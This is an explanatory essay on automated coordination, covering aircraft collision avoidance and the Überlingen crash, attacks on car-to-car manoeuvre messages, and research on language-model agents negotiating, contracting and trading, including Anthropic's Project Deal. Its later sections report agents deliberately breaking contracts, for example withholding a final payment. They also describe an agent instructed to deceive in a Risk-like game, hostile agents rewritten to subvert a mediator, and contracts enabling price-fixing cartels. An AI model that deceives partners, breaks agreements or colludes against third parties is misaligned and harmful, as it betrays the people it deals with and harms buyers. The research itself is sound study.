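Cars that negotiate with one another are still mostly prototypes, but airliners from competing companies have coordinated automatically for more than thirty years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) since the end of 1993, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009). TCAS II coordinates aircraft whose owners may never have dealt with each other, and its history includes a collision that killed 71 people.

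A coordination channel can fail by going silent, carrying false information, or delivering instructions that conflict with those from another channel. A response that is safe in one case may be dangerous in another.

### How two aircraft agree which one climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic controllers, according to the FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with information such as altitude. TCAS uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed, then divides distance by speed to estimate the time left. When this falls below a set limit, TCAS alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical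 speed. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will start within five seconds.

Two aircraft that both climb, or both descend, may be no safer than before. Their TCAS computers therefore coordinate as follows:

1. The first computer to identify the other aircraft as a threat chooses a direction, based on where the two aircraft are and how they are moving.
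2. It sends the other computer a message that rules out the same direction. If the first aircraft is going to climb, the second may only receive advice to stay low or descend.
3. When the second computer identifies the threat, it checks for such a message, chooses the opposite direction and sends a message of its own.
4. Both computers repeat their messages every second for as long as the advisory lasts.

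Occasionally both computers identify the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The computer on the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number then reverses its choice.

This tie-break settles the matter arbitrarily, like the coin toss at the narrow crossing, but the owners have little reason to dispute it. A typical manoeuvre takes an aircraft only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, so climbing costs an airline about as much as descending, and a collision would be a disaster for both airlines. Neither would gain by having its computer misreport its next manoeuvre, whereas a carmaker could gain by programming its cars to exaggerate how badly they need a gap.

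If no message has arrived from the other aircraft, the TCAS computer chooses a direction as it would against an aircraft without TCAS. This is a sensible default because two computers that assess the same positions will usually choose opposite directions anyway. A transponder that is off is a more serious problem, because TCAS cannot detect that aircraft at all. Safety studies cited by the FAA estimated that TCAS would reduce near collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few new ones.

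### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* identifies them as Bashkirian Airlines and DHL flights, respectively. Both had been cruising at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. The timeline below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), in which Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

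| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| **43** | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| **36** | Crew starts to descend; TCAS says to climb | TCAS says to descend |
| **34** | | Pilot starts to descend |
| **29** | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| **22** | | TCAS says to descend faster |
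| **13** | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller misses it |
| **8** | TCAS says to climb faster | |

The two TCAS computers gave compatible instructions. Eurocontrol, a European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required distance between the aircraft, but BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

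| | Boeing descends, as TCAS says | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS says** | Safe | Probably safe |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller says** | Collision | Safe |

The Tupolev's crew could not tell which column applied, but climbing was the better choice because it would probably have been safe in both. The TCAS advisory to climb also gave them information about the Boeing, since such an advisory usually means that the other aircraft's TCAS, if it has one, is issuing an advisory to descend. The controller's instruction gave them no such information, because he had not given the Boeing a matching instruction.

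One member of the Tupolev's crew, who had no assigned role on that flight, twice pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Their flight manual gave controllers' instructions priority in avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional aid, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. None of the crew had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

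International rules did not settle which instruction to follow either. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but the warning appeared in a mainly technical document. ICAO's operating procedures left the decision to the pilots' judgement and did not cover cases where a controller contradicted TCAS. One crew therefore followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, each with some support for its choice.

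The controller's instruction came late because he was working alone and several warnings did not reach him. He was covering two radar screens while his colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have appeared on his screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger more than two minutes beforehand but could not reach him by telephone. TCAS did not send its advisories to his screen either, so he depended on the Boeing's crew to report theirs. When they did, another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency.

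The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left. The crew had already started to descend, so this false information did not cause the manoeuvre, but it is unlikely to have helped them understand the situation.

### New rules and new software

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on a website for pilots. The FAA gives pilots the same guidance and tells controllers not to contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it.

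Giving TCAS priority over the controller in the last half-minute makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller may have spoken to only one. It also recalculates every second, while the controller's radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds. It issues an advisory only when the normal system for keeping aircraft apart has already failed. But this priority works only if all crews observe it, and at Überlingen a crew that followed TCAS collided with one that did not.

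Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could already reverse an advisory, telling the climbing aircraft to descend and the descending one to climb. But it did so only under strict conditions, to avoid frequent changes of direction. One condition was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate and stayed too close in altitude, so neither crew received a reversal. Eurocontrol's simulations indicated that with a modification engineers had developed before the accident, the software would have issued a reversal, which would have provided enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

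Version 7.1 added logic to detect when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one crew has disobeyed an advisory. The software can then give the obedient crew a new instruction based on the other aircraft's actual movement. The new rule makes crews less likely to disobey, and the software improves the chances of avoiding a collision if one does. The specification for version 7.1 was not approved until June 2008, almost six years after the collision.

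The same version replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" because some pilots had responded to the old wording by manoeuvring in the wrong direction. A correct message can have the same effect as a false one if the recipient misunderstands it.

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For a successor, ACAS X, engineers instead assign a penalty to each bad outcome, very high for a near collision and lower for disturbing the pilots or reversing an advisory. A computer uses these penalties and a statistical model of how aircraft move to calculate the expected penalty of each possible instruction in many thousands of situations. In flight, the system estimates which situation it is in, looks up the results and issues the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. This makes the trade-off between missed dangers and needless alarms explicit,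 but the advice is only as good as the model and the chosen penalties.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced standards, applicable from 3 November 2022, for two variants of ACAS X. ACAS Xa is for large commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xo adds settings that prevent unwanted alerts in situations such as parallel runway landings.

### When a car's messages arrive late or not at all

Cars have an advantage over aircraft when messages stop arriving, because they can usually slow down or stay in their lane. In a separate simulation from the one used to trace why lane changes failed, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues used a procedure like ETSI's, in which the car with priority accepts a request by changing its own planned path. If no new plan arrives, the requesting car treats this as a refusal and stays in its lane.

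The researchers measured how radio congestion affected the time from a request to its acceptance. At 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the average time was about a tenth of a second, regardless of how the cars scheduled their messages. The table shows how much longer it took at 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Congestion control here means software that limits or drops messages when the radio channel is busy. The "adaptive" version adjusts gradually, and the "reactive" version cuts back more sharply.

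| When cars broadcast their plans | No congestion control | Adaptive control | Reactive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten times a second** | 19.5% | 54.4% | 172.3% |
| **More often when another car poses a risk** | 11.9% | 39.5% | 171.4% |
| **More often when their own plan changes** | No increase | No increase | No increase |

An increase of 172% brings the average delay to just under 0.3 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time, which is tolerable for a planned lane change but could matter in an emergency. Most of the delay came from the software meant to protect the channel. At 30 vehicles per kilometre of lane, reactive control dropped more than 40% of messages from cars using either of the first two schedules.

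Cars that sent extra messages only when their plans changed had older information about their neighbours on average, but they reached agreements fastest because the channel was clear when they needed it. This also helps explain why lost messages had little effect in the other simulation, where the cars followed a similar schedule. If every manufacturer made its cars broadcast constantly as a precaution, the channel could become less reliable for all of them.

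Treating silence as a refusal works only before the cars have agreed. Once one car has started to move into a gap, silence might mean that the other car is still keeping the gap open, or that it had to close the gap and its warning was lost. The first car therefore needs to check the gap with its own sensors and be ready to abandon the manoeuvre. A time limit, like the one in the lane-change procedure described earlier, also keeps the first car from relying on an agreement that the other car hasn't renewed.

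### When the message is false

A false message is harder to handle than a missing one because it can make a car do something it would not otherwise have done. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) assesses what an attacker could do with the messages in SAE's J3186 standard. An attacker could make separate agreements with two cars that would bring both to the same stretch of road at the same time. Each agreement would look reasonable on its own. An attacker could also invent vehicles and manoeuvres to make other cars wait, or request a manoeuvre at an unsafe speed.

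The researchers, from the chip company Qualcomm, identified 16 attacks and rated eight as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. They scored each attack on how easy it would be to repeat, how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to detect, and used the most common score as the overall rating. If all three scores differed, the overall rating was supposed to be medium. Nearly all the attacks were easy to repeat because they needed no special hardware. Many of the low-risk ones involved badly formed messages or impossible values that a receiving car could reject.

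These ratings are judgements, and the majority rule would rate an attack that could kill people as low risk if it were hard to carry out and easy to detect. Monteuuis and colleagues also rated one attack as low although its three scores were high, medium and low, which should have made it medium by their own rule. The assessment is more useful as a list of weaknesses for designers to fix than as an estimate of how much danger drivers face.

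J3186 requires cars to sign their messages digitally. The receiving car uses the sender's certificate, an electronic identity document, to check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the message. This check keeps out attackers who have no certificate, but it does not show that the message is true. A legitimate participant can sign a false statement, and an honest owner's car can send one if somebody has fooled its sensors. Certificates also make attackers easier to trace, and authorities can revoke the certificate of a car that misbehaves.

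Misbehaviour detection tries to catch messages with false contents. A car can check whether a request mentions a lane missing from its map, whether two requested manoeuvres overlap, or whether its camera can see the vehicle that supposedly sent the message. It can also compare a manoeuvre message with the sender's ordinary status messages. If it finds a contradiction, it can report the sender to an authority. When Monteuuis and colleagues wrote in 2022, ETSI's draft standard for such reports covered status and hazard messages but left detectors for manoeuvre messages to a later version.

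A simple check can reject a legitimate message, such as an ambulance's request to drive far above the speed limit. Checks also depend on a second source of information, such as the car's own sensors or messages from honest cars nearby. A warning about a vehicle around a blind corner is valuable because the receiving car cannot see that vehicle, but this also makes the warning hard to verify. Revoking a sender's certificate can prevent later attacks but not the first one.

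Two of the attacks that the researchers rated as high risk consist only of declining every request or failing to answer some of them. Under J3186, one refusal ends a negotiation, so a single car can block a manoeuvre that everyone else has accepted. A car programmed only to save its own time would also refuse, so an outside observer may be unable to distinguish it from a saboteur.

The researchers suggest checking whether a car repeatedly declines requests within a short period, such as five seconds. In dense traffic, this might also flag honest cars that are already busy helping someone else. A fair check would need to take into account whether the car had been free to help. Authorities would also have to decide whether refusing help is misbehaviour at all, since the car with priority is usually entitled to refuse.

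The safest response to an unverified message depends on what would happen if it were false. A car can slow gently for a reported hazard that it cannot detect, because a false alarm would delay it only slightly. It should not pull into a gap reported only in a message. It also should not brake hard on a busy motorway because of one implausible warning, since the car behind may hit it.

### When a car's sources disagree

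A car can often handle conflicting sources by starting a manoeuvre only when all of them indicate that it is safe, and stopping if any of them indicates that it is not. If another car has agreed to leave a gap but the first car's camera shows the gap closing, the first car stays where it is. An attacker who exploits this rule can hold up traffic but will find it harder to cause a crash. The rule would not have helped at Überlingen, because neither aircraft could stop and wait while its crew worked out which instruction to follow.

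Cars will sometimes face the same difficulty. If an ambulance signals traffic to pull right and roadside equipment signals it to pull left, cars that stay put may block the ambulance, and cars that choose for themselves may block one another. Manufacturers and road authorities would need to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, and every car would need to apply the same ranking. Airlines had the equipment for such a rule before 2002, but the instructions to their crews were inconsistent.

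## Contracts and mediators between language-model agents

Pilots can rely on another airline's collision-avoidance computer because regulators require large airliners to carry equipment that follows the same rules. Language-model agents have no equivalent. Different companies build them, their owners give them different goals, and they make promises in ordinary language that they may not keep. Tewolde and colleagues found that current models mostly defect in social dilemmas when nothing stops them, and devoted most of their study to what could be added to make selfish agents cooperate.

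### Four dilemmas and four mechanisms

The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. A player who contributes gets only half a point back, but each of the other two also gets half a point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player scores that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number scores that number plus 2, and the other scores the lower number minus 2, so each has a reason to go just below the other until both reach 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who multiplies it by four and decides whether to share the proceeds.

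Six models played these games against one another and against copies of themselves: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played each game without any mechanism and then with each of four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What players can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Play the same partner again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | Partners who recognise each other |
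| **Reputation** | See what each new partner did in recent rounds | A reliable record of past behaviour |
| **Mediation** | Hand their move to a mediator that follows a published plan | A third party that can act for them |
| **Contract** | Agree to pay one another according to what each does | Someone who can collect the payments |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in principle. Their Theorem 1 covers any game with finitely many choices and any outcome that every player prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. With any of the mechanisms, the players can reach that outcome in equilibrium, even if it was not an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough chance of another round.

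The proof uses much the same plan each time. All players do their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, they all return to the original equilibrium. The threat to return is credible for the same reason as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For reputation, the proof requires a record that also covers the partners' earlier partners. Without it, an agent that defected to punish a cheat would look like a cheat itself.

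### Making cooperation the selfish choice

Suppose two agents facing the prisoner's dilemma can delegate their choices to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that one. The table shows agent A's payoff.

| | B delegates | B cooperates without the mediator | B defects without the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
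| **A cooperates without the mediator** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects without the mediator** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. The same is true for B, so two selfish agents should both delegate and get 2 each. The plan's second half is essential because if the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, the other agent could stay out, defect and get 3.

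A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which each agent that cooperates collects 2 points from the other. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only A cooperates, A gets 0 from the game and 2 from B, while B keeps 1 of its 3 points. Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract takes effect only if both sign, so an agent that signs loses nothing if the other refuses, and can expect 2 instead of 1 if the other signs.

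### How well the mechanisms worked

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average. A score of 0% matches the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% matches the payoff when everyone cooperates. The percentages for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
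|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In theory, every mechanism could have reached 100%. The gap between mediation and contracts was widest in the public goods game, where the mediator's usual plan requires all three players to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". A suitable contract is less vulnerable to mistakes because it makes cooperation the best choice for each player even if another player makes one.

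The models also had to design the mediators and contracts. Each model proposed one, and the players then voted for all the proposals they approved of. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators would have made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Models that proposed poor designs could still vote for better ones, so one good proposal was often enough.

Contracts benefited some players more than others. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Its results varied so much between repetitions that the exact figure is unreliable, but an agent can clearly sign a contract that helps the group and leaves its own owner worse off.

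### When partners keep changing

Cooperation fell from 59% of the possible gain to 32% when the models met a new partner each round, even though they could see how that partner had recently behaved. It fell further, to 23%, when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, this extra information should have helped, because the models could use it to tell a cheat from an agent that had punished one. The researchers suggest that language models may handle long histories poorly.

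The models also gave their partners little reason to build a good record. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent might therefore have done better by taking a new name than by keeping a good record. This is a serious weakness for agents that deal mostly with strangers, because creating a new account is often easy.

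### When owners switch to better agents

Owners will probably replace agents that earn less than their rivals. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of all six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that scored best against the current population. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models disappeared and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or more, because the models that used the mechanism poorly disappeared. The researchers did not run this test for reputation.

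This suggests that competition could spread cooperation once a good mechanism is in place. But the simulated owners could choose only among six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the mechanism.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested deliberate attacks in a simulated barter market. Each of 18 agents could produce one good but needed two others, and an agent could accept a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds while gradually adding hostile agents, and mediation worked best. They then rewrote the hostile agents' instructions several times to target the mediator, but even the most effective version reduced honest agents' points by only 13.3% and did not stop trade.

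Contracts had ranked first in the simpler games but did less well than mediation in this market. One possible reason is that the agents had to propose, review and sign a contract before they could carry out a deal, which gave them more chances to fail. Which mechanism works best may therefore depend on how much work each one requires per exchange.

### Promises on a board of coloured tiles

The dilemmas so far involve a single choice in each round. In many real agreements, one side has to act first and trust the other to return the favour later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called CT-Bench to study this problem. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. One player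 starts with only red chips and the other with only blue, apart from a few green chips for the corners. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

The researchers used 80 boards. On 20, both players could reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed help. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models) each played every board against a copy of itself.

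In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's future moves, but nothing forced them to pay. On average, players failed to keep 32% of their promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. A player had a stronger incentive to break a promise if it controlled the tiles next to the goal, because it no longer needed its partner once its route was secure.

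Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before they moved:

- A **formal tile contract** lists which tiles each player will pay for. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero.
- A **formal points contract** commits a player who reaches the goal to give the other up to 20 points.
- A **natural-language tile contract** is the negotiation itself. Another language model reads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the move.

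| | No contract | Formal tile contract | Formal points contract | Natural-language tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint score, as a share of the maximum** | 77% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| **Games in which both players finished** | 60% | 79% | 62% | 57% |
| **Unenforced promises broken** | 32% | 29% | 30% | 33% |

The last row understates the benefit of formal tile contracts because it covers only promises made outside them. Players with these contracts made 38% fewer unenforced promises because the game already guaranteed some of the help they needed. The models that had scored lowest without a contract improved most. The smaller Qwen model's joint score rose from 52% to 82% of the maximum, while Llama 4 Maverick, which had already reached 97%, gained nothing.

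Natural-language contracts failed because players who had them traded too little afterwards. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, formal and natural-language tile contracts both covered only about 1.3 tiles per player. Players with formal contracts usually traded for the rest. Players with natural-language contracts made about half as many further offers, often because they thought the contract was enough. With natural-language contracts, both players finished in only 46% of these games, compared with 61% when they had no contract. Misreading was not the problem, since the model that interpreted the contracts made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved.

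Formal contracts had a different weakness on boards where only the blue player needed help. Tile contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% but brought the red player no significant benefit. A points contract could benefit both. If blue needs one red chip, red loses 5 points by giving it up, but blue's score can rise from zero to about 70, and blue could offer red up to 20 points in return. Yet with points contracts, both players beat what they could have scored alone on only 10% of these boards, and on 39% the contract promised points to only one side.

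A real owner in the stronger position might refuse to let its agent sign contracts that bring the owner nothing. Formal contracts also require the agents to anticipate what will happen, which is easier on this board because every tile is visible from the start. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise terms may work less well when conditions change.

### When nobody enforces the contract

More recent models also break agreements that nobody enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate supply contracts, such as regular catering deliveries over 11 weeks. It then gave the models ready-made contracts to carry out with a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16–90% of games, depending on the model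 and its role.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest breach rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond. This is the last-round problem of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

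The researchers had told the models to maximise their own gain. Telling the models not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but profits also fell. An owner who asks an agent to be honest may therefore lose money to one who does not, unless honesty brings the agent more business later.

The models also negotiated poorly when prices and deliveries were unpredictable. They never included a clause for what to do if something went wrong unless the researchers prompted them to. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that would benefit both sides on average. The added clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil, so the models may have chosen the wrong clauses or set poor terms in the rest of the contract.

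Agents can still gain from unenforced promises, particularly at someone else's expense. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed four players in a conquest game similar to Risk, where they could negotiate privately and form alliances. Agents that could negotiate won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% for those that could not. Since only one player could win each game, negotiating helped agents take wins from others but did not remove the conflict between them.

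The language models kept 70% of their agreements in this game and human players kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers encouraged one agent to deceive when necessary, the share of its negotiations containing a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and its win rate against other language models without this instruction rose to 32.7%. The advantage might shrink if every player lied, because players would then trust promises less.

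An agent can also break a promise without intending to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses its title as the term for promises that an agent has no way to keep. For example, an agent may promise to check on an order tomorrow even though it will not run again until somebody sends it a message.

Agents can also misjudge when a promise no longer applies. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found in simulated workplace tests that larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, while smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. The study recommends that agents follow a rule about who may release a promise and keep their own record of each promise's status. Without such a rule, an outsider could cancel an agreement between two agents by telling one of them that it was over.

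### Who could enforce agreements between real owners

In the experiments where contracts worked, the researchers' software enforced them. It had an exact record of what each player had done and could move points or chips without anyone's consent. Two companies whose agents have just met may have no comparable enforcer.

Enforcement is easiest when someone already holds what the agents have promised. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank whose 15 depositors could each leave their money in or withdraw it. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a loss and gave the others more reason to leave. When the depositors had no way to communicate or make commitments, they brought down the bank in 77% of simulations.

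Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. The simulation enforced this rule, but a real bank could also enforce it because it holds the money. Paying depositors to stay helped too, but less. In another simulation, where lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans, an unpaid agreement organised by the borrower worked best. Across these simulations, success depended on getting many participants to commit early, before withdrawals led to more withdrawals.

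A third party can sometimes hold the same position. If the catering customer had deposited the full price with an escrow service, which holds money until both sides have done their part, the customer's agent could not have withheld the last payment. But the service would still need to know whether the supplier had delivered what it promised. In the simulation by Sajja and colleagues, only the supplier could see whether its ingredients had spoiled, so an outside enforcer would have struggled to tell bad luck from a deliberate breach.

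Penalties must be larger when some defections go undetected. Suppose an enforcer in the prisoner's dilemma catches only one defection in four. With the 2-point payment from the earlier contract, an agent that defects against a cooperator would average 2.5, more than the 2 it gets by cooperating. The payment would have to exceed 4 to make cooperation the better choice. A larger payment would also increase the loss to an agent wrongly found to have defected, which could discourage cautious owners from signing.

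Owners must trust a mediator even more than an enforcer because the mediator makes the decision itself. Both owners must be confident that it will follow its published plan, that it correctly identifies who has delegated to it, and that the other owner cannot secretly override it. A platform that both owners already use could play this role, but it would gain considerable power over them.

### When agents play only against copies of themselves

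Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with itself. Fu and colleagues used the same model for all ordinary participants in a simulation, as did Ng and Shen. This makes a mechanism's effects easier to see, but agents from different owners will often run on different models. Copies of one model are likely to share habits and interpret an agreement the same way. The two driving agents that had learned different conventions for emergency vehicles show how badly agents can do without shared habits.

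Tests in which a model plays against copies of itself also cannot show how often it would exploit a different model, or how well a contract would prevent this. When two copies of the smaller Qwen model break most of their promises, both do worse. If that model played against Haiku 4.5, which almost always kept its promises, it might take Haiku's help and give nothing back.

In the mixed games run by Tewolde and colleagues, Claude averaged 2.08 points in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, slightly more than it would have received from mutual cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 1.31. The mediator protected agents that used it but did little for an agent that often failed to. Such a mechanism could therefore widen the gap between owners who can afford capable agents and those who cannot.

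### The same tools can support a cartel

Theorem 1 concerns only the players' payoffs, so it applies equally to two drivers who avoid a crash and two sellers who avoid competing. Tewolde and colleagues recommend caution with their results because cooperation between agents can be collusion that harms others.

One of the paper's four games, the traveller's dilemma, already has this structure. The paper describes it as two sellers choosing prices, where "cooperation" means that both choose the highest one. With contracts, the models achieved 71% of the possible gain. Their instructions mentioned only numbers and points, so the result does not show that they would knowingly fix prices. But in a real market with this structure, the sellers would gain because buyers paid higher prices.

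A mediator would help the two sellers in the earlier market example in the same way. Suppose it sets both prices at 70 if both sellers delegate to it, and sets the delegating seller's price at 40 if only one does. Each seller earns 450 if both delegate. If only one delegates, the other cannot make a profit at any price. A contract could have the same effect by requiring either seller to pay the other 500 for undercutting it. Undercutting at 69 would then earn a seller 399 instead of 899, less than the 450 it would earn by keeping its price at 70.

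Mediators and enforceable contracts could make a cartel easier to sustain than repeated dealings alone. Without them, the two sellers had to care enough about future profits to keep the price high, and five sellers had to care much more. With either one, sellers can keep the price high in a single round, even if they never expect to meet again.

Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartels have had to police themselves. Software that holds deposits and pays them out automatically can enforce agreements without a court. It will enforce a harmful agreement as reliably as a useful one unless its operator checks who else the agreement affects. Regulators can hold that operator responsible, but sellers can also keep prices high without an operator, merely by reacting to one another.

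## Agents that buy and sell for different people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran in December 2025 among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. A Claude agent represented every buyer and every seller, and the agents bargained over things that people owned instead of the points used in laboratory games.

### A market of Claude agents

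Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. One employee wanted to come across as nice rather than a haggler, another wanted low opening offers, and a third asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck.

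The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no set protocol for bargaining and could not consult their owners. In the run whose deals the employees honored, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Asking him a single question would probably have prevented the mistake.

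Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Employees learned how the versions differed and which one was real only after completing a survey about the results.

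### When a stronger agent meets a weaker one

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | About 2 more |
| **Price when selling the same item** | $2.68 higher |
| **Price when buying the same item** | $2.45 lower |
| **Chance that a listed item sold** | 7 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance |

A weaker agent cost its owner about an eighth of the average item price of $20.05, whether buying or selling. These estimates are based on 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents also picked better opportunities. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, but that gap partly reflects differences in the items traded.

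Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides.

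This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. Twenty-eight people are too few to reveal a moderate preference, and a difference of a few dollars may matter less to them than whether the agent found something they wanted. If the fairness scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, Haiku's losses as a buyer and as a seller would also tend to cancel out in the average. But these employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, so a real customer would have even less chance of noticing the disadvantage.

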